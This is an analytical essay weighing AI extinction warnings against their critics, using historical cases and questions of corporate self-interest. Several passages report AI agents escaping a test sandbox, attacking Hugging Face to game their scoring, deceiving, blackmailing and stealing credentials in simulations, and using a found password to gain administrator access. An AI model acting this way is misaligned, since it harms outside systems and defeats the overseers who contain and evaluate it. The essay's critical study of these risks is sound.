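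The real case is even less decisive. If Hubinger's 10% risk is spread evenly over his ten years, the risk by the end of 2030 is about 4%. Survival until then would therefore favor the 0% forecast over his by only 1/0.96, or about 1.04 to 1. A catastrophe would refute the 0% forecast completely, but few or no people would be left to know it.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the extinction forecasts because scientific claims need to be falsifiable. Otherwise, she told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, they start to resemble religious arguments. She is right that humanity's survival can't refute a 10% forecast, and it can't do much to confirm a forecast of zero. But the case for catastrophe depends on a series of linked claims about what AI systems can do and tend to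 do, and people can test many of those claims individually, well before any catastrophe.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and get around it, Smartmania reports. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the staff running the test did not know this was happening, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

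These events support several links in the chain. Agents with an ordinary task took harmful steps that nobody had asked for, defeated the barriers meant to contain them and cooperated in large numbers, and the people responsible found out late. The events also involved the computers of a real company, Hugging Face, whereas before 2026 a sceptic could reply that such behaviour occurred only in artificial settings. Anthropic had seen models deceive and blackmail in simulations, for example, and in a more recent experiment a model broke out of a simulated enclosure and stole credentials, as Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* recounts.

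The July attack also weakens the argument that AI is harmless because it lacks human drives. The agents broke into another company to get a better result on a test. LeCun and Andreessen may well be right that machines have no evolved wish to dominate, but the attack did not require one. It was a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, since access to more computers is useful for almost any goal.

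An engineer like Huang can accept all of this and call it a containment failure that engineers can fix. One incident cannot show whether that view is right, because early systems should sometimes break out whether or not the alarm is justified. If this is an ordinary engineering problem, breakouts should become rarer as developers improve their controls, but if the alarm is justified, more capable agents should keep finding ways around controls that contained earlier ones.

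The rest of the chain remains untested. The agents were after a test score, and the investigators' reported findings include no plan to keep power or harm anyone. Nor did the attack show that agents could survive for long once people were determined to shut them down. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of scientists under Yoshua Bengio, was published in February, before these incidents. It judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for an irreversible loss of control, but were improving in relevant ones such as working without supervision. The incidents support its finding of improvement and do not refute its finding that the necessary abilities were lacking. Hubinger himself regards the risk from current models as low, according to Financial Express.

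Runaway self-improvement is a separate step in the argument, and a break-in provides little evidence about it. Some systems can already propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at making further changes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* describes one such system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, and notes that these results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

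The least tested step in the argument is the one from computers to mass death. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that assembling a pathogen depends on sequence, temperature and order, and that one misplaced piece ruins it. If it were easy, he said, drug design would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in effect that an AI would not need to do the physical work itself, because people already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run and a smarter system could trick someone into building the pathogen. Larsen describes a way it could happen, while Xing argues that each attempt would probably fail. The July attack does not support either view, because the agents broke into only computers.

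## How earlier warnings and earlier dismissals turned out

Huang also attacks the forecasters' record. He told Klein that every one of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, according to Christensen (2026) in *Topchef*. Taken literally, this is false. Hinton spent decades predicting that neural networks, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, would work, while most AI researchers had given up on them. In 2012 he and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network trained on two Nvidia graphics cards. Few people have profited more than Huang from that prediction coming true. But Huang repeatedly cites another of Hinton's predictions, which failed badly.

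### Radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He called it "completely obvious" that within five years, or ten at most, AI would do better at the same tasks. The opposite of a surplus followed, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, recounts. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and their caseload rose by a quarter between 2018 and early 2025. The Mayo Clinic went from about 260 radiologists to more than 400 and now uses over 250 AI models in its radiology department, The Decoder reports. (The San Francisco area is also short of 600 imaging staff, according to Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*,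 but these are the technologists who operate the scanners, so the figure has little bearing on the forecast.)

Hinton was partly right about the technology. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 model that detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and US regulators have cleared more than 700 radiology models. But he was mostly wrong about how such models would work in practice. Most perform one task on one kind of image, and their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from other hospitals. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has checked. In a 2012 study, radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images, although a reader of the article objected that the total includes meals and hands-on procedures, so a typical radiologist's share is probably higher. Faster scans also lead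 doctors to order more of them. Between 2000 and 2008, as American hospitals moved from film to digital images, imaging per insured patient rose by 60%.

Hinton has twice corrected his prediction that AI would replace radiologists. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*, he told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He was more candid in a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, where he said he had not foreseen that cheaper readings would lead to more scans. He also said he had based his idea of the whole profession on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and so took a job that involved only reading scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. He may be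 right, but he has not given a new date, so no evidence could ever count against this prediction.

The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026) draws the most useful lesson from the episode, which is that Hinton knew a great deal about AI but very little about what radiologists do, and his forecast depended on both. Extinction forecasts have the same weakness, because whether software could cause mass death depends on biology, power grids and armies, and Hinton is no expert on any of those. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) goes further and treats the mistake as a reason not to legislate. That doesn't follow, because experts who misjudge a neighbouring field can overlook real dangers as easily as imagine false ones.

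Rules also slow the spread of AI in radiology. Regulators review the models before hospitals can use them, and Medicare pays only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need anyone's approval. The failed forecast is good evidence that AI spreads slowly through a tightly regulated profession, but much weaker evidence about what it does where no such rules apply.

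### GPT-2 and the pause letter

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, and released a much smaller version instead. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), Amodei and his co-authors wrote that they feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and phishing. They also called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Later retellings tend to leave out this qualification.

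OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, publishing the full model in November. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported at the November release that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The delay can hardly explain this lack of evidence, because OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and two researchers from Brown University had published a full-size copy in August.

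Much of the criticism at the time was about how the decision was announced. The digital rights group EFF objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) argued for release. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company wanted to set a precedent for handling more dangerous research.

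OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was close to a false alarm for that model, though it did little harm, since it delayed the full release by only nine months. But it was early about language models in general. In 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert influence operations had used its much stronger later models, apparently without gaining much of an audience.

In March 2023 the pause letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and Bengio. No leading company paused and no catastrophe followed, but that doesn't make the letter a failed forecast, because the signatories had not predicted a catastrophe by any date. They wanted shared safety rules in place before companies built anything stronger. Amodei's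 criticism, that nobody could have used the extra time in 2023, is a fair objection to the proposed pause.

Even warnings that state a probability are hard to score. Suppose ten warnings about independent risks each give a 10% chance of disaster, and every estimate is right. The chance that all ten pass without harm is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so a set of accurate warnings could easily look like a series of false alarms.

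### What the sceptics got wrong

Huang himself has given advice much like Hinton's. In February 2024 he told an audience in Dubai that children no longer needed to learn to program, because AI would let everyone program in ordinary language. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* reports that two years later he said writing code is only one task in a software engineer's job, just as reading scans is in a radiologist's, and that Nvidia was hiring more engineers than ever. He hadn't said in Dubai that engineers would disappear, but a teenager who followed his advice would have had the same complaint as one who followed Hinton's.

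Other sceptics predicted limits that AI soon passed. In January 2022 LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

The forecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament were more careful but made a similar mistake. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, said recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its current panel is also substantially underestimating progress. Someone can underestimate what AI can do, though, and still be right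 that it won't kill anyone. When the institute checked the 2022 forecasts that had come due, it found no clear relation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk.

People who warn about AI have also misjudged its speed, in their case by overestimating it. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, this was true at most inside a few companies such as his own. His forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years runs until 2030. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Amodei has since put more emphasis on jobs changing.

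So far, people who said AI would never do a particular thing have tended to be proved wrong quickly, while people who predicted how soon AI would transform some part of society have tended to name dates that were too early. A forecast of catastrophe within ten years depends on judging both what AI will be able to do and how soon it will transform society, so this record is a reason to take the feared abilities seriously but doubt the dates.

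### CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. They argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. They relied on laboratory chemistry and a calculation, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

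DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, and its chairman is widely quoted as calling the theory that they deplete the ozone layer "a science fiction tale", "a load of rubbish" and "utter nonsense". Accounts that give a source trace the quotation to the trade magazine *Chemical Week* of 16 July 1975, when Irving Shapiro was chairman. They often cite it through a Greenpeace report from the 1990s and print only these three fragments, so it is best treated as a reported remark whose context is missing.

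DuPont's public position is better documented and more reasonable. In a newspaper advertisement in June 1975, the company promised to stop making any CFCs that reputable evidence showed were endangering health by depleting the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The case for further action then seemed to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16.5% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4%.

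In 1985 scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut CFC production. As late as 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three US senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic reductions. On 15 March an international panel led by NASA reported losses over the northern hemisphere as well. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out production, keeping a promise it had made thirteen years earlier.

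In 2009, a NASA-led group calculated that about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065 if CFCs had not been regulated. Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs destroy ozone, but for a decade estimates of how much ozone would be lost moved in the wrong direction.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors and its partners began adding a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking. Five workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery died in 1924. The next year the US Surgeon General called a conference where the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public.

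Robert Kehoe, the industry's medical adviser, replied that nobody had shown any such poisoning and that so useful a product should not be given up because of opinions. He too promised that the makers would stop at once if somebody demonstrated an actual danger to the public. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further research. For the next forty years the industry paid for most of that research, much of it in Kehoe's laboratory. He concluded that lead was a natural part of the body after finding it even in villagers in rural Mexico, who lived far from traffic but ate from lead-glazed pottery.

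In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who did not depend on the lead industry, argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. US regulators began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Regulators banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

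Kehoe's rule is much like Huang's advice to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm". The weakness of Kehoe's rule was that the people who demanded proof also controlled most of the research that might have supplied it. Embedded outside evaluators, the first step of Amodei's plan, would address that weakness. The comparison is limited because everyone in 1925 knew that lead was a poison and the dispute was about the dose, while researchers still dispute whether an AI that people can't control is possible at all.

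### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. The consultant Peter de Jager publicised the danger in a 1993 *Computerworld* article, "Doomsday 2000", and complained that hardly anyone was acting on it. Managers were slow to spend money on a fault with no visible effect. By the late 1990s they were spending heavily, and common estimates of the worldwide cost start at about $300 billion.

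Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. One of the more serious Y2K failures emerged months later, when a hospital in Sheffield found that its computer had miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

People still dispute whether Y2K was a false alarm. The economist John Quiggin pointed out in 2005 that countries and small firms with very little preparation did about as well as those that had spent heavily. Defenders of the effort reply that the latecomers depended less on old software, and that suppliers had already repaired much of what they used. Both sides may be right, since the fault was real and some of the money was probably wasted. Engineers could also set a computer's clock forward and see what broke, and nobody has a comparable test for superintelligence.

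### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread. About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to the danger. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this agreement in 1976.

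The biotechnology industry barely existed, so the resistance came from scientists. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, soon regretted it and became one of the loudest critics of the rules. Researchers also tested the risk directly by exposing mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and found that the bacteria were far less dangerous than the virus. The institutes relaxed the guidelines from 1979, and in 2008 Berg wrote that scientists had carried out countless recombinant DNA experiments without a reported incident.

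The danger seems to have been nonexistent or very small. But the false alarm, if it was one, led only to a seven-month pause on a few kinds of experiment and some years of strict containment, and the industry still grew. The rules also loosened when the evidence came in, which opponents of regulation often say never happens.

### Counting the false alarms

Anyone can find many cases like these on either side. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to count them in "The precautionary principle and false alarms", a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report. Critics had complained that the agency's earlier volume contained only ignored warnings, so Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for cases, mostly in health and the environment, that other writers had called false alarms, and found 88.

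They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted to prevent a harm and later evidence showed that the action had been unnecessary. Four cases met that standard: the US swine flu campaign of 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the response to southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize. They judged most of the others to be real risks, unsettled scientific questions, or alarms on which no government had acted. The swine flu campaign shows that a false alarm can itself cause harm. The United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and doctors linked the vaccine to several hundred cases of a paralysing nerve disorder.

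Only four of the 88 accusations of false alarm (under 5%) were right under a strict definition. This doesn't mean that 95% of warnings are right, because measuring that would require a complete list of warnings, including forgotten ones. The definition also excludes alarms that frightened people for years without leading to a regulation, and alarms that scientists are still arguing about. Critics of precaution add that counts of this kind leave out the products that nobody developed because of the rules.

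Still, the result weakens the common assumption that the history of regulation is full of false alarms. Critics had put forward these cases as examples, but closer examination showed that few were false alarms.

### Which past cases resemble AI

Famous cases are a poor sample of past warnings because most warnings that came to nothing have been forgotten. People remember leaded petrol because millions breathed it, and the year 2000 problem because it had a date. Successful warnings can also be forgotten, because a danger that people avert looks afterwards like one that never existed. Scientists could use known chemistry to calculate what would have happened to the ozone layer without action, and for the year 2000 problem they could at least look at countries that had done less. If the world slowed down AI and came to no harm, researchers would have neither kind of comparison to tell whether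 the slowdown had prevented any.

The failure of every earlier prediction of the end of the world is not strong evidence against warnings of extinction, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction. None of the cases described here came close to killing everyone, and in all of them people could notice their mistakes and change course. The people most worried about superintelligence doubt that people would have that chance with it.

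The case for early precaution therefore depends largely on which earlier episode AI is compared with. Hinton's prediction about radiologists makes the warnings look foolish if they are compared with forecasts about jobs. If the comparison is with industrial chemicals, Huang starts to sound like Kehoe. A biologist might think first of Asilomar and recommend a short pause with rules that loosen later. Each comparison assumes an answer to a question about AI that is still disputed, such as whether it is a product that pollutes or a technique that careful workers can contain.

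Two of these cases overlapped in 1975, when Berg's group was warning about recombinant DNA and Molina and Rowland were warning about the ozone layer. All were respected scientists with a plausible mechanism but no observed harm to point to, and Berg, Molina and Rowland later won Nobel Prizes. Nobody could have told from their records which danger was real. Experiments on mice later reduced the fear about recombinant DNA, and measurements over Antarctica confirmed the damage to the ozone layer. A forecaster's record is a poor substitute for such evidence once it starts to arrive.

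Two of the recent warnings about AI have deadlines. In November 2026 Hinton predicted a "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027, such as an AI attack that cuts off power worldwide or brings down the global payment system for a week, according to 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026). Amodei's worry that a swarm of agents could take over the internet has a deadline between March and September 2027. If either event happens, it will be hard to keep calling the record of such warnings horrible. If neither does, Huang can cite two more misses, and Hinton and Amodei can answer that the pauses and new safeguards of 2026 prevented them.

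## Whether the warnings, or the dismissals, are self-interested

Few people can examine a frontier model themselves, so most have to decide whom to believe, and a natural way to do that is to ask who would profit. Huang asked this about the companies giving the warnings and concluded that they had "ulterior reasons". The question applies equally to him. Demand for AI has made Nvidia the most valuable company in the world, as Hong notes, and anything that slowed AI could threaten that position.

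### How a warning could pay

The simplest accusation is that the warnings are advertising. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that AI costs so much to develop that its makers need investors to think it extraordinarily powerful, and that warning of human extinction makes it sound so. The warnings may also persuade buyers that AI can handle office work. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks they work as a sales pitch "intentional or not", and he accepts that the risks may be real. His claim is therefore about the effect of the warnings. A critic who wants to make a claim about motives has to show that companies give the warnings in order to sell. If they do, the warnings should get louder when a company needs money and appear in its marketing.

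A second accusation is regulatory capture, in which some or all of the firms in an industry shape the rules to their own advantage. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that companies often want regulation because a government can do things for them that they can't, such as keeping out new competitors. Each company stands to gain enough from a favourable rule to pay lobbyists to follow the details, while each member of the public loses too little to bother. Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, and found that states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks and where trucking was less of a threat to the railways.

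A compulsory safety test costing a few million dollars would hardly affect Anthropic but could ruin a start-up. A ban on open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, would remove some of the cheapest competition. If a company's motive is regulatory capture, we would expect it to support rules that cost its rivals more than they cost the company, and to oppose other rules.

In a 1983 article, Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, described how sincere and self-interested groups can support the same law. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the bans because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the two groups didn't need to coordinate. Andreessen applied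 "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI in 2023, arguing that the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted a government-protected cartel. His own firm invests in AI start-ups, which such a cartel would shut out. The pattern requires sincere people as well as opportunists, so showing that many people who worry about AI are sincere doesn't refute it. The same person can also be both, since Amodei might believe everything in his essay and still make money from the rules it recommends.

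Huang says the companies want relief from existing law, but he didn't specify which laws. Antitrust law is the most likely candidate, since rivals who agree to hold back their products look much like a cartel, and the second step of Amodei's plan would need the government's permission for a similar agreement. Huang may also have meant liability, the duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. A company might offer to follow a federal safety standard on condition that nobody could sue it afterwards. If Huang is right, the companies' proposals should contain exemptions and immunities.

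### Whether fear sells

Serazio's study of more than seventy television commercials for AI offers some evidence against the accusation that the warnings are marketing. He found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In their advertising, the companies apparently prefer to promise help with a small business. Someone who makes the accusation could reply that the frightening talk is meant for investors, who want to hear about power, and that commercials leave it out because customers want to hear about convenience.

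Anthropic had to address investors directly in October, when it published the prospectus for its stock market listing. In it, the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that this concern exists even within the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

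Securities law can explain the risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus without treating them as a confession or an advertisement. Companies selling shares in the United States have to disclose what could go wrong, and shareholders can sue over an omitted risk much more easily than over an exaggerated one. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News, for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that sprawling lists of risks are common. The prospectus is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's founders believe.

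Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence of how fear affects sales. It discloses that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, and that one of them used a password it had found to become an administrator and look at someone's personal information. This is unlikely to attract a firm choosing software for its accounts department. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the prospectus also treats a serious accident involving any company's frontier AI as a threat to Anthropic's business, because it could damage the whole industry's reputation.

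Huang's argument makes it harder to believe that the warnings are advertising. In July he said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was a greater danger than the catastrophes in the warnings, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*. Warnings that drive customers away are bad advertising, and any that attracted customers would help Nvidia too. The two claims could both be true if the warnings put off ordinary users but excite investors, though Huang has not made that argument.

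The timing fits the accusation better, since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, about ten weeks after Coxon resigned. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold them at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and that the seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own. The founders' sales come to about $1.9 billion. That is little more than 1% of their combined stake, which Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts at nearly $150 billion, so nearly all of their fortune still depends on the share price. The warnings didn't prevent a record sale, but it is much harder to say whether they raised the price, because nobody knows what investors would have paid without them.

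Soon after Coxon's post, Sam Altman said that it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to list in 2026, mainly because of growing concern about safety. An executive who thought that talk of extinction raised share prices would have had good reason to sell shares that autumn instead. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) estimates that Altman put off raising at least $60 billion, but says he may have planned the delay anyway.

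### What the companies lobbied for

Capture theory's predictions about lobbying can be checked against the public record on bills. In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, which would have required safety precautions for models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, including weaker powers for the state to act before harm had occurred. After legislators made some of these changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, which became law. SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and its strictest requirements apply to companies with revenue above $500 million.

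Both bills put their costs on the largest developers, including Anthropic, and left small competitors mostly alone, which is the reverse of what Stigler's theory predicts. But Anthropic's request to soften SB 1047 fits the theory, since the company resisted the part that would have constrained it most. Critics of that bill also argued that it would burden developers of open-weight models, who can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

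OpenAI's record is easier to criticise. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license powerful AI models. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the EU's AI Act. In April 2026, according to *Wired*, the company backed an Illinois bill that would protect developers from liability for mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage, as long as they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This is very close to what Huang says the companies want. But Anthropic opposed the bill, so he is wrong to imply that they all want the same thing.

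He is also wrong that they are "not asking for more laws", at least in Anthropic's case. The company is promoting a draft federal bill under which regulators would block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. A threshold for blocking a model doesn't by itself make smaller harms legal, so Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* is unfair when it describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people. A better objection is that a company may welcome a mild law because it heads off a stricter one. A columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) argues that the regulation the big AI firms propose amounts to self-regulation.

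The accusation of capture is strongest on exports and open models. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, a hostile opinion column, points out that Amodei has lobbied for limits on selling advanced chips to China and that Anthropic has cast suspicion on open-weight models. Chinese companies release some of the best open-weight models, so limiting their access to chips would protect Anthropic's sales. It would also help with the third step of Amodei's plan if a smaller Chinese industry made a global agreement easier to reach. Amodei could support the same export rule because he believes in the danger or because he wants to hold back a competitor, so we can't tell his motive from the lobbying.

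Capture also depends on influence over the people who write the rules, and in 2026 Anthropic had a bad relationship with them. It refused to give the military blanket permission to use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Nolan reports that the dispute was still in the courts when Anthropic published its prospectus. The dispute was about the uses of AI rather than extinction, but it suggests that Anthropic will sometimes accept a large commercial cost for something it says it believes.

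### Three replies from Scott Alexander

Alexander's essay of October 2026 is the most direct answer to these accusations. He calls all of them "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

Alexander argues first that experts without ties to the big AI companies worry just as much, and he cites the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents were mostly academics. He also compares the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio, an academic, began speaking about it the same year. LeCun, the third, is not worried, and he now runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion.

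This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear. But Alexander gives no figures for company employees alone, so "just as concerned" is an impression rather than a measurement. His reply is also weaker against the charge that companies use the warnings to capture regulation than against the charge that the warnings are advertising, because companies seeking rules that favor them benefit when many people sincerely want regulation.

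His second reply is that the executives held these views before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he took part in a discussion of the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about it. The transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, while at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared a race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

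I find no better evidence of sincerity in the dispute than this, because 

the plan Amodei published in 2026 closely resembles what he was working towards nine years earlier. Altman's history is similar up to a point. He wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. An old belief can still become a convenient one, though. Amodei's views from 2013 can't explain why he prefers one bill to another in 2026, and that is where a financial interest would be most likely to affect him.

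Alexander's third reply is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". This is a strong argument, because a company that tells the public its product may kill them invites regulation, makes its staff uneasy and gives its opponents material to use against it. No marketing department would have written Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But companies do pursue foolish strategies, and this one would be hard to call a commercial failure, since the largest share sale in history came after it.

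### The people who left

Executives who give warnings keep their jobs and their shares. Some employees have risked or given up a good deal of money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although Alexander reports that this could have cost him $2 million in equity. (OpenAI dropped the threat after it became public.)

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and employees must stay for six before any of their shares vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but his post accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, which is unlikely to raise the value of either. Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked for years and had presumably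 collected their shares, so leaving cost them less.

Wilcox finds it suspicious that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon. The firm's involvement shows that the publicity was partly organised, but it is poor evidence that Coxon didn't mean what he said, because someone who thinks that everyone may die has good reason to want publicity.

### Why they keep building

Most of the people giving the warnings go on building the technology, which is the most obvious evidence against them. Coxon addressed this in his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not really absorbed the risks. People at Anthropic understand the risks well, he wrote, but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to get there first.

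That belief could be sincere, but it is also extremely convenient, because every company in a race can make the same argument about the others to justify going faster, whatever the danger. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helps people justify pressing on.

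Anthropic's changed policy on pausing is more damaging. The company had publicly pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under its new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is consistent with Amodei's view that a company pausing alone just falls behind. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, and could have included that condition then. A promise that a company withdraws once it becomes hard to keep is little evidence of how much the company cares.

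The stock market listing may make such promises harder to keep. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that its success depends on having the best models and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures. It has also committed to paying for enormous amounts of computing, in some cases whether or not it has the customers to use it. A real slowdown would therefore hurt Anthropic, which makes Amodei's request for one more credible but also gives him a reason to prefer one mild enough for the company to meet its payments. He can't easily blame the new shareholders for whatever he decides because, according to the Los Angeles Times, the share structure gives them no say in running the company.

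### What Nvidia gains from dismissals

Nvidia's interest is simpler, and few companies have more to lose from a slowdown. AI companies buy more chips when they train larger models, so an agreement to train them more slowly would delay some orders. The loss might be smaller than it sounds, because Amodei's proposal would not stop anyone from running existing models, which also takes a lot of chips.

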